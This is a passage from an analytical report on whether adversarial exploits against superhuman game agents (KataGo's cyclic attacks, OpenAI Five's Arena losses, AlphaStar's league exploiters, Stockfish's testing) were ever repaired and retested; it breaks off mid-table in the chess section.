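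This attack won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits of search, but only 4% at 4,096. The researchers trained one more adversary from the original cyclic one, which stalls by passing on its first few moves and then plays a fairly conventional cyclic attack. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, the website's page on these experiments, this new adversary won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

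The nine rounds made the victim better at using search to avoid defeat. Both new adversaries mostly failed at 4,096 visits, where the original adversary had beaten the 2022 network 97% of the time. The new adversaries might have succeeded with more training, but this is hard to predict because the original made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

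The extra protection weakened the victim in normal games, though it was still clearly superhuman. At 4,096 visits it was about 107 Elo points below the 2022 network, compared with a loss of roughly 30 points for the hand-written rule against the pass attack.

Nine rounds may also have been too few to test the idea properly. Training strong adversaries took a lot of compute, so in rounds five to eight the researchers trained them only against victims with at most 64 visits. Three of those four adversaries were poor at beating a victim with 16 visits or more, so the victim spent several rounds training against fairly weak attacks. A longer experiment with stronger adversaries might have produced a much better defence.

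### The cost of attacking and defending

Tseng and colleagues report that training the ninth adversary took only 26% as much compute as training the victim it beat, which suggests that attacks need relatively little compute. But during the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victim, which suggests the opposite.

The figures compare different things. In GPU-days, the researchers' total for the final victim consists of:

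- 21,681 for the 2022 KataGo network;
- 282 for the victim's own training over the nine rounds;
- 2,223 for the original cyclic adversary;
- 4,109 for the adversaries from the first eight rounds.

This comes to about 28,296. The last two items are in the total because the victim needed those adversaries to train against. The ninth adversary's total is the 2,223 GPU-days for the original adversary plus 5,114 for all nine rounds of further training, or 7,337. The 26% is therefore

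7,337 ÷ 28,296 ≈ 0.26.

Most of the compute counted for the adversary is also counted for the victim. Counting only the training of the victim's own network would reduce the victim's total to 21,963 GPU-days and raise the figure to 33%. But someone who already had the eighth adversary would need only the 1,005 GPU-days of the final round, less than 4% of the victim's full total.

The other comparison leaves out the original training of both sides and covers only the nine rounds:

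5,114 ÷ 282 ≈ 18.

This is good evidence that stopping a known attack takes little compute. In the first round, the victim's results against the original adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days, less than 0.1% of the compute used to train the 2022 network. Finding the next attack took much longer. A developer who wants to find attacks before anyone else does needs compute for both. The victim's nine repairs and the eight new adversaries it trained against took 4,391 GPU-days, about a fifth as much as the 2022 network, and the ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits.

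Percentages from different papers may not be directly comparable. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the original cyclic adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, while Tseng and colleagues put the figure for the same adversary at 10%. The second figure is lower because the later paper uses a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute, partly to better account for how much KataGo searched during training.

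### Wu's explanation

In a forum discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* in early 2023, Wu suggested why KataGo misjudges rings. Its network processes the board in layers, and in each layer information mostly travels from one point to its neighbours. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can go all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties two or three times. If KataGo counted the eight liberties in the earlier example twice, it would get 16 and play as if it had time to spare.

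Wu was more than 70% confident that something like this was happening. His evidence was that KataGo usually judged a position correctly once he edited it to break the ring, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. He also estimated that large, vulnerable rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary self-play does little to train the network in a more complicated method that handles them. Tseng and colleagues later found the same weakness in a vision transformer, a network that doesn't pass information only between neighbours, so the details of the theory may be wrong. The rarity of rings is still a plausible part of the explanation.

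If rarity were the whole problem, adding positions with rings should have solved it. Wu thinks the bigger difficulty is how many different kinds there are. A ring can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be in a race against the stones inside it, those outside it, or both, and every group involved can have a different number of liberties. As a rough illustration, ten features with three possibilities each would give

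3<sup>10</sup> = 59,049

combinations. Fights without rings are just as varied, but they come up constantly in self-play, so KataGo gets plenty of practice. It doesn't seem to apply enough of what it learns there to rings. An adversary has a much easier job, because it needs only one combination that KataGo gets wrong. Once it has found one that wins, it has little reason to look for another.

This view fits what happened after each repair. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, but the next adversary won with a ring of a different size, in a different place or with different stones inside. The ninth adversary from the iterated experiment also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never played in training. That network and the experiment's final victim had been repaired separately, and both were still vulnerable to the same kind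 of ring.

There is also some evidence from inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few parts of the 26th responded very differently. Adversarial training changed those parts in much the same way as breaking the ring did. So the training seems to have affected the right part of the network, but the change wasn't general enough to cover every kind of ring.

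If Wu is right that KataGo fails because it hasn't seen enough kinds of ring, a patch that trains it on a large and varied enough collection might eventually work, though nobody knows how large the collection would have to be. Tseng and colleagues think this may be possible, and suggest either finding more efficient ways to generate attacks or making the victim learn more from each one.

### How much harder KataGo became to beat

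Adversarial training did make KataGo harder to exploit. Retraining the adversary against the May 2023 network took more computing for each point of win rate than the original attack, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might eventually make attacks require too much computing to be practical. None of the later adversaries matched the original's 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. The May 2024 result is the main reason to doubt that the computing needed was still rising, since 293 GPU-days is a small amount for these experiments.

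More search didn't solve the problem either. Tseng and colleagues compared how KataGo's results improved with extra visits against its strongest adversaries and against a copy of itself that searched 512 visits. KataGo needed more search to beat the adversaries than to beat the copy. This is strange because the copy plays superhuman Go, while the original cyclic adversary, from which the strongest ones descend, loses to a novice.

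These attacks would matter less to ordinary players if only a trained program could carry them out. Pelrine tested this by studying the adversaries' games and then playing the attacks against the December 2023 network without any computer help. His results varied a lot:

- **The gift attack** worked when KataGo searched one visit per move, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones. To make the offer, it has to search the area enough to like the move but not enough to see what happens next, and this balance is hard for a person to control.
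- **The cyclic attack found against the December 2023 network** worked at 512 visits, after more than 20 failures. He eventually succeeded by making his last threat against the ring also threaten to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to it.
- **The bigger ring found against the May 2024 network** worked at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

Pelrine found the newest cyclic attack much easier to copy than the one before it, even with KataGo searching eight times as much. He is an expert on these attacks and had plenty of games to learn from, so most players would find it harder. But he didn't need to outplay KataGo in general, which no human can do. Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

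Pelrine's three wins were all against the December 2023 network, which he kept using to compare the difficulty of the attacks, so they don't show that a person could beat the May 2024 network by hand. It seems likely, though, because the bigger ring was easy for him to copy and the adversary it came from won three quarters of its games against the May network at the same 4,096 visits.

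## The view that the exploits were never retested: OpenAI Five

KataGo stayed in use long enough for people to repair it and attack it again several times, but most of the other agents did not. On the third view, if an owner withdraws an agent soon after people find its exploits, its record can't show whether they were easy or hard to fix, because nobody either fixed them or tried and failed.

OpenAI's decision to retire OpenAI Five isn't evidence either way about whether the exploits could be fixed, because OpenAI announced it before letting the public look for exploits. If the announcement had come afterward, it might have been a clue, since a developer facing a flaw it couldn't repair would have a good reason to withdraw the agent.

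But OpenAI Five had also lost important games eight months earlier, and OpenAI kept working on it afterward. That period is a harder test of the third view, because OpenAI had time to make repairs and check them.

### From The International to the match against OG

In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost two games at The International, Dota 2's yearly world championship, first to paiN Gaming, a professional team, and then to a team of Chinese stars. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI Five had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. The losses fit a weakness that Berner and colleagues describe in early versions, which preferred big team fights to saving up resources. This strategy won games quickly when it worked, but the agent couldn't recover once it fell behind.

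The same paper lists how long each game against strong players lasted, in minutes and seconds:

| Date | Opponent | Games OpenAI Five won | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators and ex-professionals | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; Chinese stars | none | 52:29; 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | none |
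| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 | none |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | none |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | none |

Up to and including The International, every OpenAI Five win took less than 32 minutes and every loss took more than 35. After that, it won all 12 games, two of which lasted more than 48 minutes.

Those two long wins, against Team Lithium, come closest to testing whether the old attack still worked. The teams played the same version of Dota 2 as at The International, with hero line-ups from that event. But Lithium was a different opponent, and the paper doesn't report whether OpenAI Five was ever behind. After the OG match, Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, asked whether the agent had learned to handle long games or had become so strong early in games that OG never got to test it. The Lithium games slightly favour the view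 that it had learned to handle them, though the winner of a long game may have led throughout.

After the August losses, OpenAI thought the agent needed more training, bug fixes and the removal of its last hand-written rules. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, was confident that it would improve. According to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International*, he told The Verge that OpenAI's systems typically lose at first and then adapt and win.

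By April, OpenAI Five had used eight times as much computing power in training as the August version, and its experience had grown from about 10,000 years of play to 45,000. OpenAI gave the extra training as the main reason for its better results and reported that the new version beat the old one in 99.9% of games.

The rules had also changed. Until a few days before The International, every hero in OpenAI Five's games had its own invulnerable courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. The couriers kept bringing healing items, so OpenAI Five could attack almost without pause. Under the normal rules, each team has one courier, which can die, and injured heroes often have to retreat. The August version had trained under the normal rules for only six days. OpenAI didn't blame the courier change for the losses, but the April version had eight more months to train with a single courier.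 The game also received two large updates, the second about a week before the match against OG.

OpenAI removed only some of the hand-written rules. In December 2018 it let the network decide when to buy back a dead hero, which means paying gold to revive it immediately. In an earlier attempt, the network had used buyback worse than the old rule did, and the rest of its strategy had begun to adapt to games in which everyone misused it. The team solved this by introducing the change in a few training games at first and gradually extending it to all of them.

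The network also learned to choose which items to keep ready for use, about as well as the hand-written rule did. But training became unstable in the weeks before the OG match, so the developers returned to an earlier version and lost this change, as they explained in a Q&A on Reddit. The final agent still relied on hand-written rules to buy items, swap them, upgrade abilities and control the courier.

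### Repairs aimed at particular weaknesses

Berner and colleagues list 13 dated changes between The International and the OG match. Most of them added heroes, items or game updates, or gave the network more information. A few look like repairs, although the paper doesn't connect any of them to the August losses. In January 2019, for example, the team improved the network's observations of spells that affect an area. But in April a participant in the Reddit session pointed out that the bots still walked into one such spell, Shrapnel, because they couldn't see where it was. A developer agreed and said the team inevitably missed some observations.

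An earlier repair addressed how OpenAI Five placed wards, items that let a player see the surrounding area of the map. The agent often dropped them in the direction it was walking. The developers suspected this was because the same network output determined both where it moved and where it placed a ward, so they copied that output to let the network learn the two separately. OpenAI (2018) described the change after the match against the commentators' team.

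The final agent still had separate outputs, but its warding was poor. One developer was "pretty sure" that warding had been much better in the commentators' match than in April. The team theorized that the agent now dropped wards to make room for more valuable items. If so, the easy repair may well have worked at first, but a different cause later led to much the same poor warding.

OpenAI measured the effect of only one targeted repair. At one stage, all five heroes tended to stay together in a single lane, one of the three main paths between the bases, and gave up the resources in the other two. The team began assigning heroes to lanes at random during training and penalising them for leaving. OpenAI later compared training with and without these assignments and found little benefit. The comparison covered only early training and measured general strength, so the assignments may still have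 helped against particular opponents.

### The Arena

OpenAI Five Arena opened on the evening of 18 April 2019 and closed 78 hours later. OpenAI knew its one-on-one bot had been exploitable and wanted to find out whether OpenAI Five was too. Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, predicted that somebody would find a trick the agent couldn't handle. He also quoted N0tail, an OG player, who thought his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. N0tail believed the agent made exploitable mistakes about what each side could see.

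A total of 3,193 teams played 7,257 games, of which OpenAI Five won 7,215 and lost 42. This is the source of its well-known 99.4% win rate. But Berner and colleagues counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, including some that the humans left right after choosing heroes. Counting only games that both sides played to the end, the agent's loss rate was

42 ÷ (7,257 − 3,140) = 42 ÷ 4,117 ≈ 1.0%,

compared with 0.6% for all games. The lower figure includes teams that gave up before trying anything. The higher one leaves out games that people quit because they were losing, which OpenAI Five would nearly always have won. On either count, it was extremely hard to beat.

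OpenAI Five's 42 losses came against only 29 teams, one of which won ten games, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). The other 28 shared the remaining 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won just once.

Most of those single wins may have been luck or an unusually good game. The ten wins are much harder to explain that way, because they came in a row. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games. A team that wins a quarter of its games has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning any particular ten in a row:

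0.25<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.00000095.

ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how the team beat the bots. The players spread out across the lanes, avoided team fights, and killed the bots' creeps before they could reach the team's base and help destroy its buildings. They used invisibility to attack buildings and escape, then quickly destroyed the bots' main building with items suited to the task.

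GamesBeat quoted Brockman as saying that no one had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that work against bots with hand-written rules. That seems right. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, got the first human win after six hours and 459 games. The 115 players who beat OpenAI Five had an average rating of 6,500, and most were in the game's highest rank. By contrast, visitors to the 2017 tournament had beaten the one-on-one bot with much simpler tricks.

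An exploit has to be reliable, but it can be hard to carry out. The team that won ten games against OpenAI Five repeated one strategy, which relied on the agent's poor handling of invisibility and its slow defence of its main building. The team's players were surely very good, but so were OG's, and OG lost both of its games. The team most likely found a real exploit that only skilled players could carry out.

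The Arena also tested everything OpenAI had changed since August against new attacks. OpenAI Five did very well overall, but the winning strategy raises some doubt about whether its old weakness in long games was fully fixed. Spreading out and avoiding fights is a natural way to deny an agent the early team battles that favor it, and Alpha Red's win took 45 minutes. The agent may have become much better at long games and still have been weakest in them.

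The restrictions probably also helped OpenAI Five. A commenter in the discussion that Branwen started noted that the 17 available heroes did not include those best suited to splitting up and attacking undefended buildings. The ten-win team might have won more easily with all 117 heroes available, although OpenAI Five would have needed training on the extra heroes.

### What happened to the losing games

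OpenAI Five could not learn from its losses during the Arena because every team played against a frozen version that the developers had exported a few days earlier. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that this let human teams repeat whatever had worked. Keeping the same version also made the Arena a better test, because teams that won with a strategy on Friday could try it against the same agent on Sunday.

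In the Reddit session, somebody asked how the team would analyse the games that humans won. A developer replied that they would watch them "and see if we find anything unusual". David Farhi, another developer, said that adding human games to the existing training process would have almost no effect, because millions of games between bots would far outnumber them. At the time, the Arena had produced less play than about one minute of training.

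A repair would therefore have needed to make the winning situations much more common in training. The developers had done this before with Roshan, a powerful monster that guards a valuable reward. Early versions of the agent learned never to approach Roshan because it always killed them. The team randomized Roshan's health in each training game, so the agent sometimes found it weak enough to kill and learned that fighting it could be worthwhile.

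One Reddit user suggested special practice scenarios for wards and invisibility. A developer replied that the team had tried several ways of putting the agent into situations where such behaviour was easier to learn, and gave Roshan as an example. Similar scenarios might have helped the agent against the ten-win team. Brockman also thought the agent could learn to deal with invisibility, but he called its hand-written parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", so improving those would have needed more engineering.

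There is no sign that OpenAI attempted either repair. Natalie Clayton reported in *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot* that the company would use the results to develop OpenAI Five further. GamesBeat, which had interviewed OpenAI, described a narrower plan to study how much the agent made large-scale decisions and how much it simply took opportunities as they arose. OpenAI turned the agent off on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

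The team had promised a technical analysis once it had reviewed the results. In their later paper, Berner and colleagues give the Arena's totals and say it was meant to test whether unusual play could "consistently" exploit the agent. They don't mention the run of ten wins, which is the best evidence on that question, or describe how any of the 29 teams won.

### Rerun

OpenAI trained Rerun, OpenAI Five's successor, to find out how much "surgery" had saved. Surgery was the team's name for carrying the original network through more than 20 changes to its design and to the game without restarting training. Rerun started from scratch in May 2019 with the final design and rules. It took about two months and used roughly a fifth of OpenAI Five's computing power.

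Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the researchers stopped training it. The paper reports no games between Rerun and humans. The researchers measured Rerun's progress against a pool of 83 earlier agents, mostly old versions of OpenAI Five. If none of those agents spread out, avoided fights and used invisibility as the ten-win team did, the results can't show whether that strategy would still have worked against Rerun.

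Rerun may have had the same weaknesses as OpenAI Five, because it learned from the same kind of self-play and used the final version of the game set-up, including the hand-written rules. It also seems to have judged games in a similar way. The researchers had successive versions of Rerun estimate who was winning in a recording of the first game against OG. As training went on, the estimates came to match OpenAI Five's, even though the two agents had trained separately. However, that was a fairly normal game, and two agents can agree about normal games while making different mistakes in unusual ones.

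Rerun could also have had new weaknesses. Divine Rapier is a very powerful weapon that drops when its owner dies, and either team can pick it up. OpenAI Five had already learned the game when the developers added this item. When they included it from the start, the new agents got worse as they began to use it. Training went well again once the developers banned the item from the shop. If the final Rerun trained under that ban, it never practised against an opponent carrying a Divine Rapier, much as the one-on-one bot had never faced an early magic wand.

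### OpenAI's reasons and the missing weights

OpenAI had good reasons to stop. It had started the project to work on a problem that seemed out of reach for existing training methods, and it found that those methods worked at a large enough scale. Farhi said in the Reddit session that there was "not as much to be gained" from competing after the win against OG. The team planned to use Dota 2 for research on training instead. Nobody depended on OpenAI Five, so fixing the exploits would have had little practical use, and OpenAI had never promised to fix them.

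Brockman concluded from the Arena that future AI systems in general "will be able to be made robust and hard to subvert". The results support only part of this, because they show only that large-scale self-play can produce an agent that very few people can beat. OpenAI would have had to repair the agent and let the ten-win team try again to show that developers can make such an agent robust after someone beats it.

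That retest would not have needed much hardware, because a game with OpenAI Five ran on about 16 ordinary processor cores. Game updates were the bigger obstacle, because each one changed Dota 2 a little and the agent needed more training to keep up. The developers said they could have kept the agent running on an old version, but this would have taken some maintenance and been harder for the public to use. A single team of volunteers could presumably have kept it running.

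Outsiders could have run the test themselves with the agent's weights, the learned numbers that determine how its network plays. Users in the Reddit session asked OpenAI to release the trained model or the code, but the archived discussion shows no reply from the developers. The paper offers replays and supplementary files for download but not the network. No public release of the weights is known, so outsiders still can't play against OpenAI Five.

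## The view that the exploits were never retested: AlphaStar

AlphaStar lost its first public game in January 2019, and DeepMind announced the final version nine months later. In between, DeepMind developed a training method that automatically searches for weaknesses and repairs them. OpenAI Five never had such a method. AlphaStar is a harder case for the view that the exploits were never retested, because its agents faced new attacks throughout training. But all the attackers in training were other DeepMind agents, and people had few chances to try the same trick twice.

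### MaNa's live win

In StarCraft II, each player chooses one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different buildings and units. The first AlphaStar played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map. According to AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, it beat the professional TLO 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and MaNa, a higher-ranked player, 5–0 a week later. TLO normally plays Zerg. MaNa's main race is Protoss, and DeepMind counted him among the world's ten strongest Protoss players.

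The ten wins are little evidence of whether AlphaStar had exploitable weaknesses, because DeepMind used a different agent for each game. A player who noticed a mistake in one game couldn't rely on seeing it again in the next.

DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it showed recordings of the games in a livestream and MaNa played a new agent live. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss* reports that AlphaStar started better but then blundered. Its army was mostly stalkers, a basic fighting unit. MaNa loaded two immortals, heavier units that are very effective against stalkers, into a flying transport called a warp prism and dropped them in the agent's base. The agent brought its whole army home to deal with them, so MaNa picked them up and flew out of sight. When the army left, he came back. A good human player would probably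 have left a few stalkers at home. MaNa repeated the drop several times while he built a large force of immortals, and then he attacked and won.

This looks like an exploit, but MaNa played only one game against this agent, so nobody knows how reliably it worked. The ten earlier agents could observe everything visible on the map at once, while this one had to move a camera around, as people do, and had trained for only seven days. David Silver, who co-led the project, said afterwards that MaNa seemed to have found a weakness, but he couldn't tell whether it came from the camera, the shorter training or the different opponents the agent had trained against.

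The camera was probably not the main cause. DeepMind had also trained a new agent without a camera, and the two had almost equal internal ratings. However, those ratings came from games between agents, so they couldn't have revealed the problem if none of the other agents used drops as MaNa did. MaNa thought AlphaStar's worst flaw in all his games was its persistent reliance on basic units, and that this was why it finally lost the live game.

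### A new agent instead of a patch

In January, DeepMind hoped to evaluate a fully trained version of the camera agent "in the near future", but it doesn't appear to have published such a test. In October, it announced that the new AlphaStar had learned in a league that began only with agents trained to imitate people and included none from earlier experiments. DeepMind therefore neither patched the agent that lost to MaNa nor trained it further.

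The new version played all three races, always used a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. TLO, who was advising the team by then, said it felt "very different" from the January version. With so many changes, only a retest could have shown whether MaNa's drops still worked. Forty-four days of training might have fixed the problem as a side effect, or the new agents might have learned the same bad habit.

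DeepMind also changed how it looked for weaknesses. In the first league, it encouraged variety by giving agents different goals. One agent earned one point for a win, or two if it had also built a particular type of unit, the disruptor. Such goals produce unusual opponents, but not necessarily ones that target another agent's mistakes. The second league included agents trained specifically to target those mistakes.

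### How the league works

Vinyals and colleagues trained twelve agents at once. Three were main agents, one for each race, which had to learn to beat everyone. The other nine were exploiters. The three main exploiters attacked only the main agents, while the six league exploiters looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. For a main exploiter, the process goes like this:

1. The exploiter starts as a network that imitates human players.
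2. It plays against the main agents and learns whatever beats them. If it hardly ever wins, it plays some games against their older versions, which are easier.
3. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or runs out of time, the league saves a frozen copy of it.
4. The exploiter goes back to imitating people and starts a new search.
5. The main agents play the frozen copy until they learn to beat it.
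6. If they later forget how, the league brings the copy back as an opponent.

In this report's terms, steps 2 and 3 are a new-attack test, step 5 is adversarial training, and step 6 relies on repeated old-attack tests. The league created almost 900 frozen players this way, including copies of the main agents.

The fifth step depends on how the league chooses opponents. If a main agent played every saved player equally often, an exploit that only one of them used would hardly affect its training. OpenAI's developers had the same problem with human games. DeepMind's solution was to choose difficult opponents more often. If the main agent wins a share w of its games against an opponent, the league gives that opponent the weight

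(1 − w)<sup>k</sup>,

where a larger k concentrates training more heavily on the hardest opponents. The chance of playing each opponent is its weight divided by the total. Suppose k is 2 and there are three opponents, which the main agent beats in 100%, 90% and 30% of games. Their weights are 0, 0.01 and 0.49, so the agent plays the third opponent 98% of the time and the first one never. When its win rate against the third reaches 70%, that opponent's weight falls to 0.09 and its share of the games to 90%.

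This rule determined the opponents for about half of a main agent's games. Another 35% were ordinary self-play, and the last 15% were against past main exploiters and opponents the agent could no longer beat.

Searching for weaknesses took most of the computing power. Every agent used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days, so the nine exploiters used

9 × 32 × 44 = 12,672 chip-days,

compared with 4,224 for the main agents. Attackers also used far more compute than the defender in the nine rounds of attack and repair on KataGo.

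### What the exploiters achieved

To measure how much the exploiters helped, Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues with and without them, using one map and only Protoss. They rated the main agents against a fixed set of test opponents. They also compared whole leagues, representing each by the mixture of its players that was hardest to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo | Whole league's score |
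|---|---:|---:|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

On the paper's rating scale, the 284-point gain means the best version should beat the first in about three games out of four. The whole-league scores improved even more, but they are less relevant to the games against people. A league can counter an exploit by switching to another of its players, whereas people faced one main agent at a time.

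The full league also seems to have largely solved the problem of forgetting. The researchers found about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only around 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents nearly always beat older ones.

The main agents also faced 17 strategies that they hadn't met in training. The researchers chose these by hand and trained separate agents to play them, without any exploiters. One was a cannon rush, in which a Protoss player sneaks a worker into or near the enemy base at the start of the game and builds photon cannons (stationary gun towers). The main agents did better against the 17 strategies as training went on, which is good evidence of general improvement, but the paper gives no separate result for the cannon rush. A main agent also needed only 80 wins in 160 games to count as beating a strategy, so it could have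 done so and still lost almost half of its games to the cannon rush.

The main exploiters won less often as training continued, which Vinyals and colleagues took as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues suggest a different explanation. They rebuilt the league, trained it for ten days and also found that the exploiters gradually stopped beating the main agent. They think the exploiters had become worse at finding weaknesses, perhaps because each new search had to start from human-like play against an ever stronger opponent.

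Both explanations could be partly right. A main exploiter has limited time before the league resets it, so it may fail to find a weakness that exists. A better way to choose between the explanations is to check whether people could still find weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

### The games on Battle.net

DeepMind tested AlphaStar on Battle.net, the game's official server, at three stages: after it had learned to imitate people, after 27 days in the league and after all 44 days. The final version earned ratings of 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg. It won 25 of its 30 games as Protoss and 18 of 30 with each of the other races.

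These games were a poor test for exploits because AlphaStar played anonymously. During the second stage, players identified AlphaStar's accounts after 50 games, and DeepMind ended the test early. It then spread the final version's games over several accounts to make AlphaStar harder to identify. This made the ratings fairer, since most players on the server don't prepare for a particular opponent. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the games "do not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play".

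Huang and colleagues report that Grandmaster players "easily defeated" AlphaStar in some of the released replays with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. They attribute these losses to poor scouting. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing, and a player who doesn't scout may notice the cannons too late.

Huang and colleagues had an interest in pointing out AlphaStar's flaws, because they were presenting a rival agent. But the replays are public, so anyone can check them. More seriously, they don't count the losses or identify which version lost. It probably wasn't the first version, because Battle.net matches players of similar strength and that version was rated far below Grandmaster level. If it was the final version, it can't have lost many games this way, because its Protoss agent lost only five in total. They also don't say how many cannon rushes AlphaStar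 survived, so it isn't clear how reliably the opening worked.

Even a few losses to the cannon rush would be surprising after that much training against exploiters. The league must have included some cannon rushes, because DeepMind rewarded the main agents in some games for copying openings from human play. However, agents in the first league often used cannon rushes early on but later abandoned them because they were too risky. If this also happened in the second league, the main agents may have practised mostly against cannon rushes by weak players. The matchmaking rule drops an opponent once the main agent always beats it, even if a Grandmaster would play the same opening much better. The main agents would then have learned to beat only the kind of cannon rushes they met in the league, much as KataGo learned to handle only the rings it had trained on.

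In a comment DeepMind published with the results, MaNa praised the new limits on speed and vision in AlphaStar's final version but also said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". He didn't say what they were, or whether the agent still chased warp prisms.

### BlizzCon and the end of the project

AlphaStar's last known public games began two days after DeepMind published its results. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google's DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Digital Trends, 2019) reports that visitors to Blizzard's convention could play against it on 1 and 2 November. Serral, a former world champion, played it there too. Forum users reported that he lost 4–1 while playing without his own equipment or usual keyboard settings.

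Unlike the players on Battle.net, the BlizzCon visitors knew they were playing AlphaStar and could try anything they liked. The convention was therefore AlphaStar's closest equivalent to OpenAI Five's Arena. OpenAI published the Arena's totals, but DeepMind doesn't appear to have published any for BlizzCon, and the result of any cannon rush tried there is not on record.

By then, DeepMind was already winding down the project. Silver told the BBC that the lab "may rest at this point" instead of trying to reach the level of the very best players. The press reported that DeepMind considered the StarCraft II challenge complete. Unlike AlphaGo, AlphaStar seems to have ended without a formal retirement. As with OpenAI Five, the decision to stop is not evidence that the weaknesses were hard to fix.

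Besides the replays, DeepMind released a detailed description of the network and an outline of the training code, but not the final agent's weights. With enough hardware, outsiders can train a similar agent, as Huang and colleagues did. They also had a professional try the cannon rush against their own redesigned agent, rather than against AlphaStar.

### AlphaStar Unplugged

DeepMind researchers returned to StarCraft II with *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for agents that learn only from recorded human games. They released the code for an agent that imitates human players, along with an improved version of AlphaStar's network design. They also tested the final 2019 AlphaStar against their new agents, so DeepMind could evidently still run it.

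AlphaStar scored 100% for "robustness", which is in effect an agent's win rate against its most difficult opponent in a fixed group. (The printed formula gives one minus that win rate, but the published scores make sense only as the win rate itself.) The group consisted of one of the game's built-in bots and six of the new agents, so the score was not a retest of the exploits. AlphaStar's Elo rating was 2,968, while the best of the new agents reached 1,578. With a gap that large, the weaker agent should win about one game in 3,000.

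A perfect score against such weak opponents is almost no evidence about exploits. The new agents had learned from human games, so they may occasionally have tried a cannon rush or a drop, but Mathieu and colleagues don't report results for either. None of the papers describes anyone repeating MaNa's drops or the cannon rush against the final AlphaStar, and no other retest was found.

A small retest would have been easy to arrange in 2019, because the final agent ran on a single high-end consumer graphics card and MaNa was still advising the team. He could have played 20 games against the Protoss agent, using drops in half and cannon rushes in the rest. This would have shown whether either weakness was still there, though it would not have covered every attack.

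## Do open chess engines fix the weaknesses reported to them?

Anyone can retest Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero in a way that AlphaStar never was. A user can download the newest version, set up a position that an older version misjudged, and compare the two versions. Users also report such positions to the developers, so we might expect the developers to fix the weaknesses.

Open chess engines only partly fix the weaknesses reported to them. Stockfish's developers have fixed many reported flaws, sometimes by writing code for a single flaw. But the fixes rarely cover every position of the same kind, and in one user's test the newest Stockfish found fewer very long checkmates than a version from 2020.

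Most of these weaknesses are blind spots that nobody has turned into an exploit. Exploits were more common when engines were weaker. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah et al., 2023) describes how the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, the top engine of 2008, by closing the position, offering sacrifices and letting the engine overreach. Today a misjudged position mostly affects people who use an engine for analysis. Fixing it may not win the engine any extra games, which matters because Stockfish's developers judge most changes by game results.

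### How Stockfish accepts a change

Fishtest, Stockfish's testing system, plays the changed version against the current one. According to Stockfish's *Creating my first test*, a change normally goes through one test with fast games and another with slower ones. Fishtest can use tens of thousands of processor cores, according to the Stockfish 16 release notes.

Fishtest doesn't set the number of games in advance. It runs a sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible values for the change, a low one and a high one. As results come in, it calculates

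LLR = ln(likelihood of the results at the high value ÷ likelihood at the low value).

The change passes if this figure reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94. Since ln 19 ≈ 2.94, a pass requires results about 19 times as likely under the high value as under the low one, and a fail requires the reverse. A change worth the high value passes about 95% of the time, and a change worth the low value passes about 5% of the time.

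Changes that are supposed to make the engine stronger face one standard. Bug fixes and simplifications can use an easier one, called non-regression, which only requires them to do no harm. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists Stockfish's low and high values for each, in Elo:

| Standard | Fast games | Slow games |
|---|---:|---:|
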